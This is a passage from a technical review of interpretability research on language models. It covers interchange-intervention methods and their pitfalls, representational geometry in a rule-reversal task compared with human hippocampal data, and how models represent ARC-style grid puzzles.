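These searches allow only rotations, a restriction that the definition of causal abstraction does not require. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit and that different inputs always produce different activations.

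The proof depends mainly on the second assumption, that every input has its own activation. This makes it possible to build a map that works like a lookup table. For each possible swap, the map stores the algorithm's answer and sends the swapped activation to a point from which the network's later layers produce that answer. The match is perfect, but only because the map already contains the algorithm's answers.

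Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network. Interchange accuracy for $L$ and $R$ on the equality task was then nearly perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80% even when the network being analyzed still had its random initial weights.

The researchers also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, reached 100% interchange accuracy. An untrained model cannot do the task, so a perfect score does not show that a model uses the algorithm.

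### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. Even with rotations, though, Geiger and colleagues found in 2023 that random networks began to score above chance once their layers were far larger than the 16-number input.

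The best evidence for this reply comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula's steps and another to use the second's. With linear maps, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly, while the other algorithm scored only about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With the flexible map, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks, so the test no longer showed which algorithm a network used.

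But a linear map could miss a variable that a model stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. The problem may be less serious for language models, because Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that anyone has found stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

The other reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. The perfect scores for untrained models came from new sentences that reused names from the map's training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on entirely different names, even the flexible map failed on the untrained version. On the trained version, it still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. The theorem guarantees only that a matching map exists, so a map learned from limited data may still fail on new inputs.

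Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and draw a similar lesson from it. They keep their weak definition of implementation, under which a network that solves a task can count as implementing many algorithms for it. They then use generalisation to decide which mappings are worth having.

The search can fail even with a restricted map. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used such a map to look for the digit that a model carries when it adds four-digit numbers. On 64 new pairs of problems, swapping the best subspace produced the right answer in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another.

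An average can also hide that the algorithm fits some inputs perfectly and others not at all. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) separates these inputs by testing swaps between every pair and grouping inputs whose swaps work in both directions. For property inheritance, this could show whether the algorithm fails mainly on pairs such as birds and bees.

### Parasite features

Even together, the two replies leave a gap. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions into something that passes the swap test. For example, a model might have one direction that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Later layers ignore the first direction, so the model never uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

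In an invented example, the first coordinate of an activation is gender, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and a positive second coordinate makes the verb plural. "The man next to the counter" is at (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" is at (1, −0.5), so both lead to "is". The two activations differ by (2, 0). With the man as the base, swapping along the diagonal $v = (0.71, 0.71)$ using the formula above adds about (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes "are". A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model has a variable that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman.

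The researchers call this a parasite feature, and they found real ones in language models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. Testing on new inputs might not expose the problem. In the example, the diagonal would work just as well for "the queen" and "the king", because the unused direction separates them too.

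The property-inheritance study used a rotation and tested it on new pairs of nouns, so it meets the conditions set by both replies to the theorem. Its subspace could still combine a direction that separates members from non-members but that the model doesn't use with another that pushes the answer towards "yes". A further test could swap only along the difference in means between members and non-members, measured at the second noun. In the example with the man and the woman, the corresponding difference is (2, 0), and swapping along it leaves the verb unchanged. If swapping along the difference for category membership does change the answer, the model probably uses the information that separates members from non-members.

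## Detecting an unannounced rule change

In a reversal task, unlike the tasks so far, the rule changes partway through the prompt without warning, and a solver can discover the change only from feedback. Zeng and Wang (2026) gave such a task to people and language models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. They examined how models represent the current rule and whether this explains why models are often slow to adapt when it changes.

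### Four words and a hidden rule

Each session uses four nonsense words, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru". On each trial the solver sees one word and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns 25 or 5 dollars and a wrong one earns nothing. A session contains 10 to 16 blocks of 15 to 32 trials. The correct answer for all four words flips from one block to the next, so the session alternates between two rules. Zeng and Wang call the rule in force the context.

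Suppose that "baf" and "zir" went with "left" before a switch, and "teq" and "dru" went with "right". The table shows the first five trials after the switch for two solvers. One works out that all the pairings have flipped, and the other relearns each word separately.

| Trial after the switch | Word | Correct answer now | Solver that infers the flip | Solver that relearns each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
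| 1 | baf | right | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| 2 | teq | left | left | right (wrong) |
| 3 | baf | right | right | right |
| 4 | zir | right | right | left (wrong) |
| 5 | dru | left | left | right (wrong) |

Both solvers inevitably get trial 1 wrong. After that, they differ on trials 2, 4 and 5, where a word appears for the first time since the switch. They perform the same on trial 3, because both have already seen the new answer for "baf".

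Zeng and Wang classify each session by its accuracy on the first of these informative trials after every switch (trial 2 in the example). They count the session as showing inference if that accuracy is significantly above 50%. This criterion is demanding for a short session. With 12 switches, a solver needs ten correct answers, so one that inferred the flip nine times would count as showing no inference.

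### How often do models infer the flip?

The main experiments used 11 open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Before any extra training, they inferred the flip in 16.2% of sessions. Larger models did so more often, with a correlation of 0.83 between the share of sessions in which a model inferred the flip and the logarithm of its size. Four proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally did better than the open-weight ones, but people inferred the flip far more often than the models did.

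Part of this human advantage comes from how Zeng and Wang selected the sessions. They excluded 17 of 58 people for scoring below 80% overall, whereas a model only had to score above chance just before the switches. We calculated that someone who relearns each word separately, with no mistakes beyond the four this requires in an average block, would get about 83% right, while someone who infers the flip would get about 96%. The 80% threshold therefore removes people who relearn word by word and make a few extra mistakes, which raises the share of people who infer the flip among those who remain.

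People and models also received different feedback. A person who wrongly answers "left" sees a reward of zero. According to the study's methods section, the models' prompts always listed the correct response and its reward, whatever the model had answered. The prompts therefore never showed a model its errors, and it had to detect a rule change from the contradiction between the newest line and earlier ones. With only two possible answers, both kinds of feedback give the same information, but a reward of zero may be a clearer sign that something has changed.

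On the first informative trial, the open-weight models averaged 45%. A solver that only relearned word by word would score close to zero there, so the models must react to the switch in some way. But a model that became unsure after the surprise would score about 50%, so the average is not evidence that they often inferred the new rule.

In the sessions classified as showing inference, accuracy fell to nearly zero on trial 1 and then jumped to about 80% in models and over 90% in people. Zeng and Wang take the similar curves as evidence that models and people adapt in the same way. However, they had selected these sessions for high accuracy on the trial where the jump occurs, which explains much of the similarity.

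### Is the context the same for every word?

To infer the flip, a model has to use evidence from "baf" to change how it responds to "teq". This would be easiest if it represented the context in the same way for both words. Zeng and Wang used two measures from neuroscience to quantify this invariance.

Cross-condition generalisation is the accuracy of a linear classifier that learns to tell the two contexts apart on some words and then has to do so on others. Chance is 50%. The parallelism score compares directions instead. For each word $w$, let $d_w$ be the average activation in context 2 minus the average in context 1. The score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of words:

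$$\text{PS} = \underset{w \neq u}{\text{average}}\ \frac{d_w \cdot d_u}{\lVert d_w \rVert \, \lVert d_u \rVert}$$

Here are two invented arrangements of two words in a two-dimensional activation space.

| | baf, context 1 | baf, context 2 | teq, context 1 | teq, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Not parallel | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | (5, 0) |

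In the parallel arrangement, changing the context adds (0, 2) for both words, so the parallelism score is 1. A classifier trained on "baf" could learn that a second coordinate above 1 means context 2, and this rule also works for "teq". In the other arrangement, the change adds (0, 2) for "baf" and (2, 0) for "teq". These vectors are perpendicular, so the score is 0. The classifier trained on "baf" now assigns both "teq" points to context 1 and gets one of them right.

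Ordinary decoding trains the classifier on every word, so it succeeds in both arrangements, just as a probe can read a relation that a model stores separately for each question format. A model with the second arrangement has all the information about the context, but what it learns from one word does not carry over to the other.

### What differs when a model infers the flip?

Zeng and Wang recorded activations twice in each trial, first before the next word appeared and then after it, just before the answer. They used only trials that the model answered correctly. The table compares scores from sessions with and without inference. To compute these scores, Zeng and Wang divided the trials into eight groups by context, correct response and reward, and tested whether the classifier generalised to groups it had not trained on.

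| Measure of context | Before the word, no inference | Before the word, inference | After the word, no inference | After the word, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Parallelism score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Even in sessions without inference, a classifier could identify the context about 90% of the time before the next word appeared. The difference between the two kinds of session was larger after the model read the word. When Zeng and Wang trained the classifier on two of the words and tested it on the other two, it scored 0.75 without inference and 0.85 with it. In the higher layers, the scores were 0.81 and 0.92. The models represented the identity of the word almost perfectly in both kinds of session, even in the lower layers.

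According to Zeng and Wang, a model has the information it needs to infer the flip but fails to because its representation of the context is not consistent enough across words. This would resemble failures on analogies where a model encodes a relation but does not apply it.

The figure of 0.90 supports this account less than it seems to. Most trials come well after a switch, when the model has already seen several words under the current rule. The classifier can do well on these trials even if the context is unclear on trial 2, where the model makes the error that needs explaining. Neighbouring trials also share almost all of their text. Because Zeng and Wang split individual trials between training and test sets, a classifier could partly succeed by identifying which stretch of the session a trial came from. Testing it on whole blocks held out of training would prevent this.

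The scores for generalisation and parallelism are high before the word because the model has no information yet about which word is coming. Its activation therefore cannot depend on that word, and a context direction that works for one upcoming word will work for the others. Only the scores after the word show whether the model keeps the context separate from the word it has just read.

Model size could explain part of the difference after the word. The comparison pools sessions from all 11 models, and the larger ones both inferred the flip more often and had more decodable contexts. Comparing sessions in which a model inferred the flip with sessions in which the same model did not would control for size.

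Zeng and Wang made one comparison within the sessions that showed inference, between trials the model got right and trials it got wrong. The context geometry was weaker on the wrong trials, especially in parallelism, as their account predicts. But many errors in these sessions occur on the first trial after a switch, when everything the model has read still points to the old context. If the analysis includes those trials, the weaker geometry could simply reflect the model's lack of evidence for the switch.

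### Training for the task and training for the geometry

Stronger evidence comes from two training experiments. Both left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added ones.

| Training | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first informative trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 45% |
| Predicting task sequences | 76.1% | 77% |
| Parallel geometry only | 43.2% | 63% |

In the first experiment, the models learned to predict the responses and rewards in reversal sessions. Zeng and Wang then tested them on new sessions with new nonsense words, so the models could not succeed by remembering the answers for particular words. Across all layers, the parallelism score for context rose from 0.48 to 0.64, and cross-condition generalisation rose from 0.59 to 0.67. Practice therefore improved both inference and geometry, but the improvement in geometry could be a by-product of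 whatever improved the answers.

The second experiment aimed to change the geometry directly. The models still read complete sessions, but the training did not reward them for predicting anything. Zeng and Wang averaged the activations for each of the eight combinations of context, response and reward. For each of these three variables, they then computed four difference vectors, one for each setting of the other two. For context, one of the four is the difference between the contexts when the correct response is "left" and the reward is 25 dollars. Up to scaling, the training minimised

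$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k} \sum_{i < j} \big(1 - \cos(d^{\,k}_i,\, d^{\,k}_j)\big)$$

where $k$ is context, response or reward and $d^{\,k}_1$ to $d^{\,k}_4$ are the four difference vectors for that variable. The loss is zero when all four vectors point the same way for each variable.

The effect depended on which layers the training targeted. Accuracy on the first informative trial rose by 21 percentage points when Zeng and Wang applied the loss to the higher layers, by 17 points for the middle layers, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points for the lower layers. The higher layers also showed the largest difference in context geometry between sessions with and without inference.

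### Is the geometric training clean evidence?

To sort activations into the eight groups, the training uses the true context and the correct response on every trial. Zeng and Wang describe the method as needing no additional annotations, yet these labels contain the solution to the task, which a model normally has to infer. The training therefore did more than change how the models arrange information they already had.

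This matters because a model cannot make its context vectors parallel unless its activations differ between contexts. If they barely differ for some words, the difference vectors are mostly noise and point in unrelated directions. The loss therefore rewards a model for inferring the context as well as for representing it consistently. It also rewards the model for inferring and consistently representing the correct response, which is the answer itself, at the token just before it answers.

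With the labels, the model still has to connect its representation to the right answer word, because the loss does not specify which direction means "left". The labels also have only a weak effect in the lower layers, so their benefit depends on where they are applied. However, the lower layers may be too early for a model to combine the current word with the history of the session, in which case training there would fail whether or not the geometry matters.

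A fairer comparison would be to train a second set of models with the same labels but reward them only for making the context and response decodable, in any arrangement. If the models trained for parallel vectors still inferred the flip more often, the parallel arrangement would explain the difference.

One could also test the explanation without training. One would average the difference in activation between contexts for three of the words, then add that average to the activation for the fourth word on a trial where the model is about to give the old answer. If the answer flips, the model uses the same context direction for all the words. If only the fourth word's own difference vector flips it, the model stores the context separately for each word. Neither training experiment distinguishes these two possibilities in the original models.

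### Do stronger models notice a changed rule?

Psychologists often use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to study how people react to a changed rule. A person matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which of these is the rule, and the rule changes after several correct matches in a row. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), Kennedy and Nowak found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 25.1% right after a switch.

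Newer models do much better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 11 people. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row, and the score for each rule was five divided by the number of guesses needed. A solver that made one error and then found the new rule would need six guesses and score 0.83. People averaged 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models could. The best models matched or exceeded the human range when the cards were described in text. Weaker models given images made most of their errors after finding the right rule, either drifting from it or returning to one the feedback had already excluded.

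An AI agent can also cope with a change without working out what has changed. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. When the reliable group silently changed to one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed the task in 87% of turns. But only a quarter of its tool calls went to the reliable group, because it called all three groups in about half of the turns. An instruction to keep using whatever had worked last, and to switch after a failure, raised its average score for staying with the reliable group from 0.14 to 0.86. GPT-5.5 could evidently follow the changes well with this strategy, but did not adopt it by default.

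These studies show that the strongest models do not share the low rate of inference found in Llama and Qwen models. Because the studies measured only behaviour, they do not show whether the stronger models represent the current rule more consistently.

### The hippocampal benchmark

Zeng and Wang took their task design, criterion for inference and geometric measures from a 2024 study of the human brain by Courellis and colleagues. In *The shape of our thoughts*, the researchers describe recording more than 3,000 neurons in 17 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw images instead of nonsense words, but the hidden context worked in much the same way.

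When patients could infer the change, neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, represented the context in a form that generalised across conditions. The researchers did not find this effect in the other areas they recorded. The effect appeared both in patients who had worked out the rules and in those who had had them explained.

As in the patients, cross-condition generalisation and parallelism for context were higher in the language models when they inferred the flip. But in the patients, a representation of the context was one of the features that distinguished successful inference, whereas a classifier could read the context from the models about 90% of the time even when the models did not infer the flip. Zeng and Wang suggest that this is because a model has the full history of the session in its prompt, while a person has to remember it.

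They also call the higher layers "hippocampal-like", which goes further than the evidence. They compared the results of similar calculations on model activations and on recordings from neurons, but never compared the activations and recordings directly. The geometry is also not specific to the hippocampus. Benna's abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) reports it in two areas of the monkey frontal cortex as well as in the hippocampus, and describes similar representations in a simulated network trained by the standard method.

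The resemblance may arise because the task favours this geometry. A system that has to apply one piece of evidence to several words can do so simply if the context shifts every word's activation in the same direction. Brains and language models could both develop this solution through different mechanisms.

### Matching brain responses to model activations

*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025) compared models and brains more directly, though on a task without any rule changes. Twenty-five people chose the missing last icon, from four options, in sequences that each followed one of eight patterns, such as ABCDDCBA. Eight open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters did the same with words. People got 82.7% right on average, and the three largest models got 75.0% to 81.8%.

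While people inspected the sequences, the researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. They averaged this activity over the moments just after a person's eyes came to rest on an icon. They used RSA to test whether patterns with similar activations in a model also produced similar brain responses in people. For each model, they chose, without using the brain data, the layer that best separated the eight patterns.

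The correlation over the front of the head averaged 0.61 across the eight models (p = 0.010). It was only 0.16 for brain activity around the moment of the answer and 0.02 for activity at rest before the trial, so the match depended on what people were doing. The correlation was weaker for individuals, at 0.19 on average, because averaging over people removes much of the variation between them.

However, eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and the patterns differ in more than their abstract structure. AAABAAAB contains two different icons and ABCDEEDC contains five. If brain responses and model activations both depend on the number of different items, they could correlate even if neither represents the pattern as a rule. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the brain responses also varied with how long people looked at the icons.

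The match also had little to do with how well a model performed. The two most accurate models were not the most similar to the brain responses, and even models that did poorly on the task showed some similarity. This limits what the comparison can explain about errors, since a model can share part of the human similarity structure and still choose the wrong icon.

Research on ordinary language suggests the same. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that neither word prediction nor information compression explains which layers best predict brain activity. It suggests that the match between brains and models mostly reflects stable similarities in how they represent words. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) argues that such correlations show functional similarity but do not establish a shared mechanism.

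Geometry can still help tell strategies apart. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* points out that two animals can perform equally well when one has learned each response by rote and the other uses the task's structure, and that recordings from the prefrontal cortex can reveal which strategy an animal uses. For pattern completion, Pinier and colleagues propose comparing patterns with the same number of icons. If the match between people and models remained under that control, it would be better evidence that both represent the abstract pattern.

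## Grid puzzles: layout, operation and concept

A single relation decides the answer in the repetition and equality tasks, but a grid puzzle combines several features: how the scene is arranged, which objects matter and what happens to them. Researchers can therefore ask which of these features a model's activations reflect most strongly, and whether that explains which puzzles the model gets wrong.

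The best-known grid puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input grid. In one such puzzle, the input grids contain several lines, some of them enclosed by other objects, and the output grids are the same except that the enclosed lines are green. The solver has to recolour the enclosed lines in the new grid and get every cell right. Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

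ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023, is a simpler set of puzzles in the same format. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "Center", "Count" and "Inside and Outside".

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in this year's ARC competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on it with the standard software, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

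### Four labels for every puzzle

To study how models represent such puzzles, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new ones. They made 100 puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, 1,600 in total, each with three worked examples and ten test inputs. The program builds every puzzle from three parts:

- **Layout:** what the input grid contains, such as a hollow rectangle and some single coloured cells.
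- **Selector:** which objects the rule applies to, such as those inside the rectangle.
- **Action:** what happens to them, such as turning green.

The concept limits which parts can go together. With the parts above, the puzzle belongs to "Inside and Outside". If the selector instead picks objects above a reference object and the action stays the same, the puzzle belongs to "Above and Below". Half of the concepts, which the researchers call predicate concepts, are expressed mainly through the selector, and the other half, the action concepts, mainly through the action. "Count" is an action concept because its puzzles all require the solver to display a number.

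Reviewers found inconsistent or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of the puzzles, and the team corrected them. A person who did not know the intended concepts then named the right one for 96.75% of the puzzles, so the labels describe concepts that people can recognise.

### Measuring which puzzles lie close together

The main model in the study is Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight reasoning model released in February 2026. Mondorf and colleagues recorded its residual stream at the last token of the third example, the bracket that closes the output grid. By then the model has read all the evidence for the rule but has not yet seen the test input. They repeated this with eight different sets of examples for each puzzle and averaged the results. If $h_{t,v}$ is the activation for puzzle $t$ with example set $v$, the puzzle's representation at a given layer is

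$$h_t = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{v=1}^{8} h_{t,v}$$

They also subtracted the mean over all 1,600 puzzles, so that only differences between puzzles remained. The averaging suppresses whatever changes from one example set to the next, so it gives a cleaner representation than the model has when it solves a puzzle from three examples.

The separation probability measures how well these representations group by a label. Take a puzzle $i$, a puzzle $j$ with the same label and a puzzle $k$ with a different one. The score is

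$$P\big(d(h_i, h_j) < d(h_i, h_k)\big)$$

where $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity. Ties count as half. The researchers averaged the score over puzzles within each label and then over labels, so 50% is chance whatever the number of labels.

Like RSA, this score can be low even when the activations contain the feature. In the four-prompt example, separation by relation is 100% when the relation axis is longer than the format axis and 50% when it is shorter.

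### From layout to action

In Qwen3.5-27B's early layers, the puzzles grouped mainly by layout. Separation by action rose from 61.6% at the first measured layer to a peak of 73.4% at layer 39, and was still 70.5% at the last layer.

The researchers also trained VARC, an image-processing transformer with only 18 million parameters, on the three examples of every puzzle. VARC learns a list of 512 numbers for each puzzle, called a task embedding, and uses it with the input grid to produce the output. The table compares these embeddings with Qwen3.5-27B's activations at layer 39.

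| Label | Qwen3.5-27B | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar shift from layout to action, with peaks of 68–70% for action. In Qwen3.5-27B, separation by action reached 76.0% among the predicate puzzles and 66.2% among the action puzzles, so the grouping by action does not come only from concepts that are themselves actions.

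The model tends to place "recolour the objects inside" closer to "recolour the objects above" than to "remove the objects inside". The tendency is moderate, since a score of 73.4% means that a puzzle with a different action was closer in about a quarter of comparisons.

### Does the model represent the action or the look of the grids?

Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues restricted the comparisons to puzzles $j$ and $k$ with the same type of layout and similar visual features. For each example, the features included the size of the grids, the share of each colour and the number of cells that changed. Under the strictest matching, separation by action at layer 39 fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. Using a larger set of visual features instead of the model's activations gave 60.0% on the same comparisons.

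This rules out grid size and colour as the main explanation, but it is weaker evidence against texture, because the matched features record how much of each colour a grid contains, not their arrangement. One family of actions fills objects with stripes or checkerboards, which look similar whichever rule selected the objects. A model that represented only "the outputs contain checkerboards" would group these puzzles together without representing any operation.

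A stricter test would swap the input and output grids in each example. If a rule makes rectangles grow by one cell on every side, the swapped version makes them shrink, but the prompt contains the same grids. An activation that reflects growing should then shift from the puzzles that were originally about growing to those that were originally about shrinking.

### Where the models fail

Qwen3.5-27B was the most accurate of the eight language models in the study, at 63.5% over all test inputs. Its accuracy varied widely between concepts. The table shows some of the concepts on which it did best and worst, with its accuracy on the original ConceptARC puzzles for comparison.

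| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B, new puzzles | Qwen3.5-27B, original puzzles | VARC, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 83.3% | 97.8% | 16.7% |
| Above and Below | 73.4% | 93.3% | 37.1% |
| Inside and Outside | 58.0% | 80.0% | 38.5% |
| Order | 40.3% | 73.3% | 0.1% |
| Same / Different | 36.3% | 95.6% | 12.6% |
| Count | 33.3% | 91.1% | 5.3% |

The model did very well on the original puzzles for counting and sameness, so its low scores on the new ones do not show that it lacks either concept. The answer to an original "Count" puzzle is usually a separate bar whose length shows the number. In the new "Count" puzzles, the number appears as coloured bars or stripes on top of the input grid, which may be harder to interpret. The original puzzles may also have been in the model's training data, since they have been public since 2023. Mondorf and colleagues suspect this because they judged the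 new puzzles no harder than the old ones.

Qwen3.5-27B was also inconsistent across test inputs of the same puzzle. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.2%. At least one model solved all ten on 68.9% of the puzzles, so the puzzles are not the main obstacle.

However, solving all ten is a demanding standard, because a model that knows the rule and draws 90% of its grids correctly would meet it only 35% of the time. Writing the rule as a program and testing it on the examples can reduce these drawing errors. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that do this with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from the same family. The agents scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

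### Does the grouping explain the failures?

The grouping by action cannot explain why, on about 70% of the puzzles, the model solved some of the ten test inputs and failed others. All ten follow the same three examples, and the model reads from left to right, so its activation at the end of the third example is identical each time. The difference must arise later, when the model reads the test grid, reasons about it and writes the output. Random sampling of the text also adds some variation.

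The differences between concepts are also hard to explain this way, because much of the difficulty of the hardest concepts remains even when a model knows the action. A model may recognise that the output should display a count and still miscount, or that it should rearrange the objects and still compare their heights wrongly.

Qwen3.5-27B did best on "Center", which is a predicate concept like "Same / Different". This is evidence against explaining failures on "Same / Different" by saying that the model represents the action but not which objects to apply it to. "Same / Different" does depend on selecting the right objects, and the selector had the lowest separation, but that low score may reflect a small share of the activation rather than missing information. In a two-dimensional plot of VARC's embeddings, the puzzles that expand objects formed one cluster. Within it, puzzles about objects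 inside a region were separate from those about objects outside, and "above" was separate from "below". Such plots can exaggerate clusters, so a better test would be to train a probe for the selector on puzzles with one action and test it on puzzles with another.

Mondorf and colleagues call the link between representation and behaviour correlational. They suggest moving a puzzle's activation towards another cluster to see whether the model then performs that cluster's action. This would show whether the model uses the grouping. Explaining errors would also require moving the activations of puzzles the model fails towards the correct action and seeing whether accuracy rises.

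### What VARC's failures suggest

VARC separated the actions much better than Qwen3.5-27B (86% against 73%), but it solved only 17.6% of the test inputs, so clear grouping by action is not enough for good performance. The two separation scores are not strictly comparable, because VARC's training pushes the embedding to encode the puzzle's rule, while Qwen3.5-27B's activation at a closing bracket also has to help predict the next token.

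When the researchers retrained VARC with 24 examples per puzzle instead of three, its accuracy on the same test inputs rose to 77.4%, and the share of puzzles on which it solved all ten test inputs rose from 2% to 58.3%. These results exceed those of every language model in the study, but VARC had been trained on many examples of the test puzzles, while the language models were given three examples in a prompt.

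The improvement suggests that with three examples, VARC often learned a partial rule or a shortcut that fitted them. Its embedding could then place the puzzle among those that recolour objects without specifying which objects to recolour. Comparing the embeddings before and after the extra training would test this. If they separated puzzles by selector better after the training, but by action only about as well as before, the missing part was probably the selector.

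Training on more examples does not guarantee that a model learns a general rule, either. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on many variations of ARC puzzles. Accuracy dropped sharply when only the grid size changed, and further training examples brought uneven gains.

*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether VARC uses its task embedding. VARC usually adapts to a new puzzle by adjusting the embedding and the rest of the network together. Fixing the embedding at random values or zero barely reduced accuracy under this procedure, so the network does not need to use it.

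They then froze the network and trained only the embedding, which makes up less than 0.01% of the parameters. This solved 17% of the test puzzles in the original ARC. Because nothing else had changed, the embedding must have supplied what was specific to each puzzle. A linear probe on embeddings trained this way also identified the correct one of ConceptARC's 16 concepts 60.6% of the time, compared with 21.3% under the usual procedure and 6.2% by chance.

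When Deliège and colleagues relearned the embeddings of puzzles from VARC's original training, the new embedding was close to the old one for 91.2% of the puzzles the model solved and 77.1% of those it failed. Well-placed embeddings are therefore associated with success, though both could result from a puzzle being easy to learn.

### Do right answers come from the intended rule?

A solver can also produce the right grid for a reason that has nothing to do with the concept. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking three proprietary models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to state the rule as well as draw the grid for the 480 test items of the original ConceptARC. They compared the results with those of people in an earlier study. With text grids, o3 got 77.1% of the items right,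 and people, who saw pictures, got 73%.

In one puzzle the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person wrote exactly that. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but it relies on an arbitrary code, and it produced the wrong grid for the test input. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle of the input, Claude found the least frequent colour codes and picked the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

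When the models could also run Python code, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or did not express the intended concept. The figure was similar for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

The comparison with people is somewhat uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. People might also use digits as clues if they had to work from them. The models' stated rules seem to reflect how the models reached their answers, since the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

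The pattern reversed when the puzzles were given as images instead of text. With images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%, and Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models had often identified the concept but could not apply it accurately, partly because they got the size of the grid wrong. Accuracy alone would therefore overstate how well they identify the concepts in text and understate it in images.

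These stated rules could help to test the grouping by action. One could ask Qwen3.5-27B for its rule on each puzzle and check whether its activations lie closer to those for other puzzles with the same action when it states the intended rule. If the activations were just as close when the stated rule relied on colour codes, the grouping would be weak evidence that the model had understood the puzzle.

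### Five uses of one rule

Someone who has understood a puzzle's rule should be able to do more with it than complete one grid. In a follow-up, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave models the examples from a puzzle and set five further tasks:

1. Write a program that carries out the rule.
2. Judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it.
3. Invent a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
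5. Given an output grid, find an input that would produce it.

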